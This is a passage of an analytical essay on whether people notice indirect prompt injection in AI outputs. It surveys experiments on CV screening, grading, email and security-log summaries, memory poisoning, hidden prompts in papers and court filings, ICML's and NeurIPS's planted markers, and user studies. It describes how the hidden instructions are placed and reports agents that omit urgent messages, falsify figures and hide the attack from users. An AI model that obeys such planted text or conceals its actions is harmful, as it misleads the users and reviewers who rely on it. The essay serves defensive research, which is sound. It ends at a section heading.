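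In the last experiment, a long and convoluted hidden instruction asked the model to present particular weaknesses as strengths, including Becker's poor grade. The standard version praised his supermarket job in absurd terms but left out the grade. The reasoning version presented even the grade as a strength, but it also wrote that his basic SQL was "reframed as" something more impressive. A reader can spot that phrase without seeing the CV, but a recruiter who knows nothing about hidden instructions could easily take it for clumsy writing.

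With the simpler instruction, the reasoning version had also written in its working notes that it had been told to select Becker despite his weak CV. A recruiter who saw those notes would need little other evidence of the instruction, but one who received only the finished letter would not know the notes existed.

Wirth's study covers one model family and a handful of runs, and it did not test recruiters, so it shows what kinds of traces can occur but not how common they are. Its choice of candidates also makes the manipulation unusually easy to question, since few people would hire a former cashier over a researcher for this job without asking why. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) found that injections work best when candidates have similar qualifications and few of them cheat. If two applicants are nearly equal, either ranking looks reasonable,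 and checking their CVs may not show which one the model would have preferred without the injection.

### What can be seen in the output alone

A hidden instruction is most obvious when the model mentions it. In Bonifazi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o mini gave one paper a score of 1 and penalised it in the review for containing a hidden prompt. The injection backfired, and anyone who read the review would learn about the prompt.

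A model's explanation can also reveal an instruction that it followed. In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including newer ones such as Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on real student answers to 30 questions. On average, 56.9% of the attacks raised the score, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly resisted two of the three types. In the explanations for successful attacks, the researchers often found statements that the model was following an updated instruction. They give no count, so it is unclear how many of the inflated scores a careful teacher could have caught this way.

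The teacher may not see the model's explanation, because practical grading systems usually return only the final score, according to the same study. A company that hides the explanation to keep the screen tidy also removes the one place where evidence of the hidden instructions might have appeared. Showing it would take little effort, and software could search it for such evidence. The researchers added a filter of this kind, which withholds the score if the explanation looks abnormal.

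Apart from these admissions, a reader who has only the output can look for a harsh comment beside a high mark, a strange phrase or a score that the model almost never gives. To find the other traces, the reader has to compare the output with something else. The candidate's CV can reveal an invented skill, and a rival's CV can reveal a false claim about that rival. When Copilot's comment fits its inflated 9, only the student's answer or the comment Copilot gives without the injection can show that the mark is wrong. Getting that second comment requires someone to remove the injection and run the model again, so in practice the teacher has to go back to the answer.

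## Whether altered summaries give themselves away

A teacher who doubts a mark can read the essay. People usually ask for a summary because they don't want to read the source, so most of them never see the text that would expose a false one. Summaries also rarely contain contradictions like a harsh comment beside a high mark, because they don't have to justify a verdict. Readers expect them to leave out most of the source, so an omission is unlikely to look suspicious.

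An injection can replace real details with false ones, drop an important item or slant the description. It can also leave the summary intact and influence what the assistant recommends weeks later. The evidence on whether people notice any of this is indirect because the experiments on injected summaries measured what models wrote and did not show those summaries to unsuspecting readers.

### False details in an email summary

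Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (August 2026) describes a small test that shows how completely a hidden instruction can replace a summary. Gibney, who works for Forcepoint, a company that sells email security, built a simple summariser for Microsoft Outlook and gave it two versions of the same business email, one with a hidden instruction.

The recipient saw 537 characters of text. The model received 1,009, because the summariser also passed on 472 characters that Outlook did not display. These contradicted the visible email and told the model not to mention them. Gibney decided in advance which details to look for and ran each version ten times:

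| Detail in the summary | Clean email | Email with hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Real contact's name | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Real deadline | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| False amount of €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date and time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one. A summary that mixed the two versions might have contained conflicting dates, which any reader could spot, but none of the summaries had conflicting dates or mentioned the hidden text.

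The only cue was a slightly oversized gap before the email's sign-off. Few people would find that suspicious, and someone who relies on the summary may not open the email at all. Anyone who compared the two would catch the error at once, because the email's visible text gives the real amount and deadline. A recipient who knew roughly what the invoice should be would have a good reason to check.

Gibney tested one message on one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in a system with no safeguards, which he calls the most vulnerable way to build one. He set the model's randomness to zero, so the ten runs are closer to one result repeated ten times than to ten separate tests. They don't show how often such an attack would work on a commercial product.

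A wrong figure can survive some checking. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, studied a related problem without injected instructions. One spreadsheet displayed its total as $1,000 but stored it as 1,000,000, because its formatting showed amounts in thousands. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot all gave the stored figure in ten out of ten trials, without mentioning the difference. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5 checked the total against the items and found that they added up, because the text it received had the wrong scale throughout. A user who asked the model to double-check its sums would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

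A summary can get a total wrong even when no one has attacked the file. In Li's sample of real files, 7% of spreadsheets had a displayed value that differed materially from the stored one. A wildly wrong total is therefore a good reason to open the file, but weaker evidence that anyone tampered with it.

### Changes that show only beside the clean summary

In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) asked two open models to summarise web pages with and without hidden instructions. They read the summaries and judged that the instructions had affected 41 of 140 (29%) from Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 22 of 140 (about 16%) from Google's Gemma 9B IT. Both rates are much higher than those Khodayari and colleagues later found for commercial models on injections from real websites.

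Some changes would have been obvious to readers. In the paper's main example, the hidden instruction told the model to write like a pirate, and it did. Llama 4 Scout often repeated the injected instruction or changed its style. Other summaries misrepresented facts, but the paper doesn't report how many summaries changed in each way. Verma and Yadav also knew what each instruction asked for. Their 29% therefore doesn't measure how often readers would notice the changes or how well the changes were hidden.

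The researchers also compared each injected summary with the clean one automatically. ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order, averaged 0.30 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.33 for Gemma, where 1 would mean identical wording. A second measure, which compares meaning, averaged about 0.70 for both models. These scores suggest large changes, but an ordinary reader sees only one fluent paragraph and has no clean summary to compare it with.

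The scores may not reflect manipulation, since much of the difference between the summaries is probably ordinary variation in wording. A model can word an honest summary in many ways, and Verma and Yadav do not report how similar two clean summaries of the same page would be. Their averages also include the many pages where they saw no effect from the injection. Llama 4 Scout followed almost twice as many injections as Gemma, yet the two models' scores for meaning were nearly the same.

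Word overlap can also fail in the other direction, by missing an altered summary. If an injection changed only the amount in Gibney's email summary, the two versions would share almost every word and score as nearly identical. Verma and Yadav recommend manual checks because automated scores can miss subtle manipulation.

### The urgent email that the summary leaves out

When an altered summary only leaves something out, it contains no false detail for a reader to check. In the inbox scenario from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the injected marketing email makes the assistant mark the message about a critical deadline as read and then give the user an ordinary summary of the other messages.

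The summary doesn't mention the deadline, and the message no longer stands out as unread, so the user may miss it even if she glances at her inbox. She would probably find out only if she already expected the message or someone followed up with her.

This was one of 41 scenarios. Across all of them, 8,648 of the 271,588 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. Participants could try attacks, read the replies and submit only the promising attacks for judging. About 13% of the 67,634 submissions succeeded.

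Dziemian and colleagues used two tests to decide whether an attack had succeeded. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, such as marking the email as read. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One was always concealment, and another might be whether the agent gave a false explanation for its actions. The reply had to score above 7 on every criterion. Only 32 scenarios used both tests. Seven checked only the action, so a success in those doesn't show what the user could see.

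Getting a model to take the harmful action was the harder part. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it about 16% of the time, and the most robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, did so only 1–3% of the time. After a harmful action, Gemini's reply passed the second test about 53% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5's about 24%. The other replies either left some trace of the attack or failed a different criterion, even though participants had to hide the attack to win a share of $40,000. An attacker who didn't try to hide it would presumably leave traces more often.

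Dziemian titled his article on the competition *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a stronger claim than these results support. No human users took part, so we don't know what users would have noticed. The model that judged the replies in their place may have been too strict, because it was given the harmful action to look for and could mark a reply down for a slightly uncertain tone that a hurried user would ignore. It may also have been too lenient, because it had no information about the user's affairs. Someone waiting for a contract would find it odd if a summary left the contract out, however smoothly the assistant wrote it.

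The attackers also had unusual advantages. They saw the conversation in advance, and the organisers had asked companies to switch off the extra filters that normally protect some of the models. Newer models resist attacks better, though unevenly. Schneier on Security reported that on a later Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and at least 16.5% of the time against other companies' models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government centre that helped analyse the data, adds that successful attacks on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too. That matters for someone whose email program uses a cheap, undisclosed model.

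### Summaries that play down an attack

The competition shows that a model can leave something out when told to, but the competition's success rates cover many kinds of harmful action. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured summaries separately, using security logs, the records that companies keep of traffic to their systems. These logs store the web addresses and usernames that an intruder types. If a company asks a model to summarise its logs, the intruder can include an instruction in that text to play the attack down.

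The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, 120 log entries that recorded attacks. With the most effective type of injection and no defences, 96% of the summaries left out the attack, softened it or concluded that it needed no response. When the model instead had to label each entry as benign or malicious, the same type of injection made it call an attack benign only 17% of the time. Writing a summary leaves the model more to decide than choosing a label does, including what matters and how strongly to put it.

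The model completely ignored another type of injection, and none of those summaries had these faults, so it was not simply bad at recognising attacks. Defences helped, but not enough. Telling the model that the log contained untrusted data reduced the 96% to 75%, and also filtering out suspicious phrases reduced it to 27%.

According to the paper, none of the 96% contained an explicit verdict that the traffic was benign, so software that searched for such a verdict would have missed them all. That claim is doubtful, because the paper's own example of a successful attack is a summary that describes the entry as "routine application traffic" and says it "has been classified as benign". An analyst could catch a false sentence like that only by opening the log, and the sentence gives her a reason not to. Pandey and Bhujang did not test analysts, and they reported omission, softening and false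 reassurance as a single figure, so readers can't tell which was most common.

### Honest summaries leave things out too

A reader who notices an omission in a summary can't conclude from it that someone tampered with the source. Li gave four chat assistants a manual whose footer stated a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi and asked them to summarise it. Gemini left out the limit in all ten trials and Claude in six, while ChatGPT and Copilot always included it. The manual contained no instruction to omit anything. The likely cause is that software that converts Word files to text may read only the main body. More than half of the real Word documents in Li's sample had footers.

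Omissions are also common in medical summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh, 2026) describes software that looks for missing facts in AI summaries of hospital stays. Two doctors reviewed its findings for 25 admissions. On average, each summary had 5.6 omissions that at least one doctor confirmed as clinically meaningful. None of these summaries involved injections, so a doctor who treated every important omission as a sign of manipulation would have a very high false alarm rate.

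Like people, software has trouble finding omissions because the output contains nothing to inspect. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tested detection methods on 80 pairs of summaries. Both summaries in a pair covered the same source, but only one included a particular fact. The researchers scored each method by how often it would rate an incomplete summary as more suspicious than a complete one, where guessing would give 0.5. The best existing method they tried, which compared the summary with the missing fact, scored only 0.64.

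Their own method changes the source instead. For example, if a report says that nearly three quarters of schools did well, the researchers change this to two thirds and measure how much the change lowers the probability a language model assigns to the same summary. The probability should fall if the summary mentions the three quarters, because it no longer fits the source, and should change little if it doesn't. The method raised the score to between 0.76 and 0.83, depending on the model.

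Part of that improvement came from the model's sensitivity to wording. When the researchers corrected for the effect of rephrasing the fact without changing its meaning, the scores fell to about 0.6. Someone also has to choose which fact to test. This could work for a hospital that always wants allergies in its summaries, but it is little use to the person with the missing email, because if she knew to ask about the deadline, she could search her inbox.

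### Slant

A slanted summary can be accurate and mention everything important but still mislead the reader. There is less evidence on injected slant than on omission. Pandey and Bhujang counted softened descriptions but did not report them separately, and Verma and Yadav mention shifts in tone without saying how many were subtle. The closest evidence about readers comes from studies of AI summaries without injected instructions.

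In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), researchers showed people search results with AI summaries that emphasised either benefits or harms. When asked whether the page had included an AI summary, about 20% of participants answered incorrectly, either missing a summary that was there or reporting one that wasn't. The researchers suggest that the label was too small and that people who know little about AI may not have recognised the text as AI-written. Someone who doesn't realise that an AI wrote a passage is unlikely to wonder whether a hidden instruction has influenced it. However, the question only asked whether a summary was present, so the answers don't show how many people would recognise a slant.

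Participants in *First Impressions* were often influenced even by AI summaries they had marked as unhelpful. The researchers argue that making such people more sceptical may not work, because they are already sceptical and don't realise that the summary has shaped their judgement. If this also applies to injected summaries, a general warning that AI can make mistakes would do little to protect readers from a slanted summary, though it might still prompt someone to check a number.

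Even checking the source may not show whether a summary was altered. Anyone who opens Gibney's email can see that the amount in the summary is wrong. But if a summary of a product review mentions the poor battery life only in its last sentence, honest readers may disagree about whether that is too late. Undisclosed advertising in chatbot answers raises the same problem.

### Influence that appears in later answers

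Sometimes the summary is fine and the manipulation affects a different conversation. Many assistants have a memory that stores facts and preferences for later use. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant recommendations in this memory through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source.

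Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies, in links in email traffic. The companies were real businesses in fields that included health, finance and law, and one was a security vendor. Some prompts asked for trust and also put whole passages of marketing text into the assistant's memory. Ready-made tools for building the buttons were freely available.

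The instruction in these links arrives as the user's own request, not in the page the model summarises, so strictly the links are not indirect prompt injection. Microsoft notes that documents, emails and web pages can also carry instructions aimed at memory, but it counted only the links. It counted attempts, and did not measure how many assistants stored the instructions or how much their later answers changed. Microsoft wrote that the effects varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

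Microsoft gives an invented example of the danger. A finance chief clicks one of these buttons on a blog post and gets a useful summary. Weeks later, he asks his AI assistant to compare cloud providers, and it strongly recommends the company behind the blog. His firm signs a contract worth millions. He has forgotten the button, and the assistant doesn't mention it in the new answer.

Because of the delay, checks that work on an ordinary summary would fail here. If the finance chief compared the blog post with its summary, they would match. If he checked the sources for the later recommendation, he might find nothing wrong, because the instruction is in neither the post nor those sources. Software that scans documents for hidden text would also miss the button's instruction, which was never in a document he gave the assistant.

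He did have one early chance to notice. The full request is part of the link, so it appears when a user hovers over the button and again in the assistant's input box. But people click such a button to save time, and many will not read a request they didn't have to type. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This may reveal the planted preference, but Dziemian and colleagues warn that a manipulated model can also invent a plausible reason.

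The list of saved memories, which most assistants let users open and edit, is the more reliable place to look. The finance chief would easily recognise an entry praising a cloud provider as something he never wrote. But a confident, well-argued recommendation gives him no reason to check the list.

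## Real cases in which hidden instructions were noticed or missed

In real incidents, unlike in the experiments on models, people had to decide whether something looked wrong, mostly without knowing there was anything to look for. The evidence is patchy because in most incidents someone found the instruction in the document rather than recognising a manipulated output, and in some no AI had produced an output at all.

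### Requests for praise in research papers

On 1 July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that papers from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden requests for favourable AI reviews. According to The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* (2025), these were preprints, which authors post online before peer review, and most were in computer science. One paper The Guardian saw had the instruction in white text just below the abstract. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Zhicheng Lin counted 18 such manuscripts and sorted the instructions into four types, from a plain request for praise to a detailed evaluation framework.

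Nikkei found the instructions in the papers themselves, so its discovery doesn't show whether an AI review of one of them would have looked wrong. It is also unclear how long the instructions had been online. The blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML* traces the idea to a social media post from November 2024 and a research paper from December 2024, both meant to expose the weakness. If the authors got the idea from one of these, their instructions could have been public for seven or eight months before anyone reported them.

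One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the hidden text as a legitimate test of whether reviewers were using AI against the rules. Authors had reason to suspect that some were. One researcher told The Washington Post that perhaps one paper in ten received at least one review from ChatGPT (*Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers*).

Lin rejects this "honeypot" defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. An author who only wanted to expose a reviewer could have asked for a harmless phrase. A request for praise is also a poor trap, since a favourable review doesn't prove that an AI wrote it. And the reviewer might not have broken any rule at a publisher such as Springer Nature, which permits limited AI use if reviewers disclose it.

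People were still finding such instructions by hand more than a year later. Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review* (2026) describes how Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who investigates suspect research, found one in a preprint. The text was tiny, sat inside a figure and matched the colour of the graph. Out of curiosity, Brown had searched the PDF for a word that hidden prompts often contain, then zoomed in on the match. The journal's version of the paper no longer has the text.

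In what appears to be a separate case, *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* published a paper containing a hidden prompt. The publisher has since retracted the paper. The people who handled it before publication either missed the instruction or saw it and didn't stop the paper. But if none of the reviewers used AI, there was no manipulated review to notice.

### The planted phrases at ICML

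In 2026, ICML's organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers, to detect reviews written with AI. They adapted a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* by Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who wanted an alternative to software that guesses from a text's style whether an AI wrote it. Such software would repeatedly accuse a person who happens to write like a chatbot. Rao and colleagues instead choose a marker at random from a long list and hide an instruction in the paper to include that marker in the review. A reviewer who writes without AI doesn't know the marker and is very unlikely to use it by chance.

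The study used three kinds of marker: an opening phrase, a rare technical term and an invented citation. The invented citation appeared in 98.6% of AI-written reviews on average, and more than 94% of marked reviews kept their marker after another model paraphrased them. The test for these markers gave no false alarms in over ten thousand reviews. Most of the models were from 2024 or earlier.

For the conference, Agarwal and colleagues compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF for a model to include both phrases in its review. They searched the submitted reviews for each paper's pair of phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden instruction. The organisers acted only against reviewers under Policy A, who had agreed not to use AI.

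The chance of drawing any particular pair is less than one in ten billion. Even if a human review happened to contain ten of the listed phrases, the chance that the two phrases drawn for the paper were among them would be about 1 in 300 million. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one Policy A review.

The conference flagged 795 reviews by 506 people. That was about 1% of all reviews, including those by people who were allowed to use AI, so the share among Policy A reviews was presumably higher. Of the 506 reviewers, 51 had more than half of their reviews flagged. The conference also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because a reviewer serving on the paper's behalf had broken the agreement.

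These reviews are real manipulated outputs that people submitted, so they are closer to direct evidence than any experiment on models. They contained phrases that the reviewers had not chosen and that could expose them. The trap was public knowledge for almost the entire review period, so anyone who recognised the phrases had a strong reason to delete them. Most of the 506 reviewers therefore probably never noticed the phrases.

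But the result does not give a notice rate, because ICML could count only the reviews in which the phrases survived. Roughly:

flagged reviews ≈ copied reviews × compliance × (1 − share who noticed or edited)

"Copied reviews" are reviews that a Policy A reviewer took from a model that had read the marked PDF. "Compliance" is how often the model included the phrases. It was over 80% for most models that the organisers tested shortly before the submission deadline. Nobody knows the value of the first term or the last term.

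ICML's count of 795 flags doesn't show how many reviewers removed the phrases. Suppose compliance was exactly 80%. The same count could have come from about 1,000 copied reviews if no reviewer noticed or edited out the phrases, about 2,000 if half the reviewers removed them, or about 10,000 if nine in ten did.

Two estimates from other conferences can't supply the missing number, because neither counts copied reviews by people who had promised not to use AI. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* mentions a 2025 conference where 21% of reviews were probably AI-generated, and Rao and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024 had some AI assistance.

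The last term also combines reviewers who don't notice a planted phrase with those who notice it but don't report it. The first group may delete the phrase simply because they are shortening a paragraph. The second has good reason to keep quiet, since reporting the phrase would mean admitting to using AI. ICLR's rule that reviewers hand over their exchanges with a model could help, because organisers could compare what the model wrote with what the reviewer submitted. But they would see only that a phrase had disappeared, and would still have to ask why.

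How often ICML reviewers noticed hidden instructions might not show how often people would notice a manipulated grade. Rao and colleagues designed their markers to be inconspicuous, and a stock phrase doesn't change a paper's score, so a reviewer could agree with everything in the review and see no reason to question it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method may catch only the most careless people, who paste in a PDF and copy out the answer. More attentive reviewers might have noticed the markers more often.

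### Reviewers who found the trap at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, which bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, also planted hidden instructions in its 2026 submissions. Some reviewers found them while still reviewing. Sören Auer, who had eight papers to assess, exposed some of the instructions by converting papers to Word. He told The Transmitter that he had assumed the first paper's authors put the text there and had initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it on Reddit.

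Sara Atito found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed, and in the copy of her own paper that the organisers had prepared for reviewers. A reviewer could easily have made Auer's mistake with her paper. Auer suspects that other reviewers have rejected papers for the same reason. NeurIPS told reviewers not to penalise the papers, but only in reply to those who reported the text.

Auer noticed real hidden text but drew the wrong conclusion about who had hidden it, which the text's presence alone doesn't show. The content of the instruction is a better clue. An author trying to cheat would want praise, but the NeurIPS instruction was to use stock phrases that favoured nobody. A reviewer who had never heard of planted markers might not realise why that mattered.

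Both reviewers found text in a document, which shows that a trap can fail because careful people find it. Their experience doesn't show whether they would have recognised the phrases in an AI-written review. NeurIPS told The Transmitter that it couldn't discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective.

The practice also damages trust. Auer argued that organisers should not treat their reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and shared its methods with NeurIPS, said researchers there had overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of colleagues pasting in AI reviews.

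### Planted markers in assignments

Teachers can use the same method to catch students who paste an assignment into a chatbot and hand in the reply. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) presents a tool that adds an invisible instruction to an assignment's text. A chatbot that follows the instruction begins its answer with a reminder that students should do their own work and ends it with a fixed code on a separate line. Both are much easier to see than ICML's phrases, so a student who submits them probably hasn't read the answer at all.

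The study did not test any students, so it also doesn't show how often people notice hidden instructions. The researchers gave each model four assignments, three times each, and combined the results with published reports on how the models handle invisible text. Several models from Anthropic, Google and xAI included the code every time. GPT-5 never did, apparently because OpenAI's software removes the invisible characters before the model receives them. If a whole class copied its answers from GPT-5, the teacher would find no codes and might conclude that nobody had cheated.

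In later tests, the researchers added an ordinary request about the format of the answer. Gemini 3.6 Flash then left out the code in all six trials, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still included it in all six and Grok 4.5 in five. A student using Gemini 3.6 Flash who only wanted a tidy answer would have avoided the trap without knowing it existed. Claude Opus 5 told the user about the hidden instruction, so even a student who was barely paying attention could have learned of it.

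Aiersilan and colleagues advise teachers to announce the policy in advance and to treat a match as a reason to talk to the student, not as a verdict. They accept that announcing it makes the marker easier to defeat, because students then know to look for it, but they think the policy still deters copying.

### Hidden text in court filings

A Connecticut judge found a hidden instruction without using AI. On 24 July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, filed a motion that contained, in tiny white text, instructions for any AI that read it to agree with him. According to *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Harris Beach Murtha, Judge Walter Spader was working through the case on paper when he noticed odd stretches of white space in a couple of Elliott's filings. He looked more closely,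 found the text and on 31 July ordered Elliott to explain it.

The judge noted in the court's order, which Koebler (2026) quotes in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, that the filings seemed to have more white space than Elliott's others. The gap in Gibney's test email was a similar clue, but someone who receives a single email from a stranger has no others from that sender to compare it with.

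Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings, so the judge had no manipulated output to notice. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* reports that he denied the motion after reading a printed copy. But Elliott's opponents could have given the filing to an AI tool, and the hidden text was addressed to any model that read it.

Elliott kept hiding messages after the court's warning, including on the morning of the hearing on 4 August. He said he had been auditing the court's AI and that the later messages were a joke. Two days later the judge withdrew his permission to file electronically, so Elliott must now file on paper at the clerk's office, where white text is harmless. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) explains that the judge punished the attempt even though it had affected no ruling.

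Elliott's audit defence is similar to the preprint authors' defence and has the same weakness. An audit needed only a harmless phrase, but his text sought a result in his favour. Elliott told Koebler that there were only two possible outcomes: either the court used no AI and nobody would ever discover the instruction, or an AI would encounter it and the audit would have worked. In fact, a person found it, an outcome he had left out. He also left out the most damaging outcome, in which an AI followed the instruction and nobody realised.

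In May 2026, Galileu, an AI tool that Brazilian labour courts use to process filings, detected hidden text in a petition to a court in Parauapebas before any person noticed it. *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026), an AI Incident Database entry, reproduces a statement from the court that developed the tool. According to the statement, Galileu alerted its user and blocked the text while processing the document. The judge examined the passage himself, then fined the two lawyers responsible 10% of the amount in dispute, or about $16,000.

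The hidden text told the AI to contest the petition only superficially. The defendant normally contests a petition, so the lawyers may have been targeting the other side's chatbot rather than the court's software, which caught the instruction.

Other Brazilian cases soon followed. On 25 May a member of the country's national lawyers' institute described the practice as increasingly common and cited a São Paulo judge who had ordered a lawyer to explain hidden instructions in a petition (Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros, *Prompt injection em petições judiciais*, 2026). Galileu then caught another attempt in the state of Bahia, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

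### The cases that nobody reports

Galileu found two of these three cases. As more courts use software that looks for hidden text, reported cases will rise even if lawyers cheat no more than before, though the practice may well be spreading in Brazil too. Where no such software is used, an incident becomes public only if someone happens to notice it and tells others.

In most known cases, the hidden instruction failed. In Connecticut no court AI read the instruction, and in Parauapebas a filter blocked it. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* contrasts these cases with a December 2025 test of Vincent, a legal research assistant that had no such filter. Researchers from PromptArmor, a security company, hid text in a document and got Vincent to display a fake login screen. The developer fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. The public knows about this successful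 attack because the researchers wanted to publicise it, which a dishonest litigant would not.

*Prompt injection stories*, by Masnick and Moody, quotes an earlier warning from Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel that hidden text could bias a summary without the judge ever seeing the text. If a judge relied on such a summary, the losing side would have no particular reason to search the filings for white text, because unfavourable rulings are common. The lack of such cases on the public record is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. The week it took to find Elliott's text can't be taken as typical either, because an average delay would leave out instructions that nobody has found yet.

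Cases are also more likely to be reported when someone finds the hidden text than when someone only notices an odd output. Brown, Auer, Atito and Spader all found text in a document. That could be because manipulated outputs rarely look suspicious, but it could also be because hidden text is evidence that a person can show to an editor or a judge. An odd summary is only grounds for doubt, and someone who distrusts one may ignore it and read the original without telling anyone.

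Conferences could remove part of this bias by searching every submission, as *Hey, Neurips and ICML* urges. They would then know how many papers contained recognisable hidden instructions, whether or not a reviewer had found them. They still wouldn't know how many reviewers had received a manipulated review, or how many of those had believed it.

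## Experiments on whether users notice that an AI is steering them

In most real cases, nobody can say how many people read a manipulated output and believed it. Experimenters can measure this because they plant the manipulation themselves, but they don't all measure the same thing. Suppose a chatbot recommends a hotel because the owner has hidden an instruction on the hotel's website. A user may notice that the chatbot describes this hotel at length and the others in a line. She may recognise the influence by suspecting that the recommendation serves someone else. Or she may resist it by booking another hotel. She can do any one of these without the others. For example, she may book elsewhere only because she dislikes the location, or spot the sales pitch and still like the hotel.

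In at least one experiment, people saw outputs that indirect prompt injection had altered. In most of the research, though, the chatbot's operator or a script does the steering, so the evidence about injection is indirect. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) explains that an operator can give the assistant a promotional goal directly, whereas an outside seller controls only some of the material the assistant reads. The user sees a recommendation in both cases.

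### A direct test of injected outputs

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people each complete three of nine office and everyday tasks with AI agents. The researchers had compromised every agent but did not tell the participants. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the attacks worked 98.9% of the time in advance tests.

Five tasks used indirect prompt injection. In the hiring task, hidden text in one CV led the agent to inflate that applicant's qualifications. In a medical task, a hidden instruction in a depression questionnaire made the agent report a dangerously high score for a patient who was not severely depressed. The other injections altered a cover letter, an assessment of a programmer's code and the answer to a web search. The remaining four attacks targeted the agents' memory or tools, though one also began with instructions in an email.

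Participants answered a questionnaire about whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Among those who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% correctly described the attack. The paper presents 8.6% as a share of participants, but it is probably a share of manipulated outputs. Elsewhere the paper counts 85 of the 303 people, or 28%, as having perceived an attack, which fits with 8.6% of outputs if each person had three chances to notice one and some had stronger warnings. If 8.6% is a share of outputs, it is a notice rate in the strict sense.

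The overall rate covers all nine attacks, but the rates for single tasks are similar. The rate for the medical report was 7.3%, although participants rated that attack the most serious. In the cover-letter task, the hidden instruction made the AI give a common word a German spelling. Any careful reader could see this, but only 6.3% of participants reported anything odd.

Nobody in the study judged clean outputs, so there is no false alarm rate. "Unsure" counted as noticing, so some of the 8.6% might have said the same about an honest cover letter. On the other hand, describing the attack, as 2.7% did, is a stricter test than a recruiter needs to pass, because a recruiter only has to distrust the ranking and open the CVs.

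The questionnaire may have made people more suspicious. It revealed the cover letter manipulation two questions after asking whether they had noticed anything. Anyone who answered it before starting the next task had good reason to be suspicious, which would make the low notice rate more striking.

Other participants got stronger warnings. With a reminder beside every reply, the notice rate was 20%. With an alert that interrupted the task and required the user to acknowledge it, the rate was 25%. Three quarters of the manipulated outputs therefore passed as normal even with a warning designed to stop people in their tracks. The paper gives these rates for four of the tasks:

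| Task | What the attack did | General warning at the start | Interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | Gave a word a German spelling | 6.3% | 40% |
| Web search | Made the agent invent citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Travel | Inflated a competitor's price | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | Leaked private data and deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |

The alert helped most where users could check the output quickly, by rereading a letter or looking at a search result. A manipulated grade is probably closer to the travel task, since checking it means marking the essay again. These percentages are rough because the alert group is given as 99 people in the paper's text but 60 in its tables. If the tables are right, each task had about 20 people in that group, and 15% is three people.

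Every task contained an attack, so the study can't show how people would react to alerts about honest outputs. Some participants who missed the attack took the alerts as a sign of a well-run system. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

About three quarters of participants said beforehand that they often check AI outputs, but they noticed no more attacks than the others. One participant described checking the first few items and trusting the rest. People who reported little trust in the output noticed 23% of attacks, compared with 7% for everyone else. But participants rated their trust after seeing the output, so noticing something odd may have lowered their trust, rather than low trust helping them notice.

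IT professionals did slightly worse than other participants (6.8% against 9.6%). Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox", but the gap is only a handful of answers. It also doesn't show how recruiters would judge the CVs or doctors the medical report.

### Advertising that reads as advice

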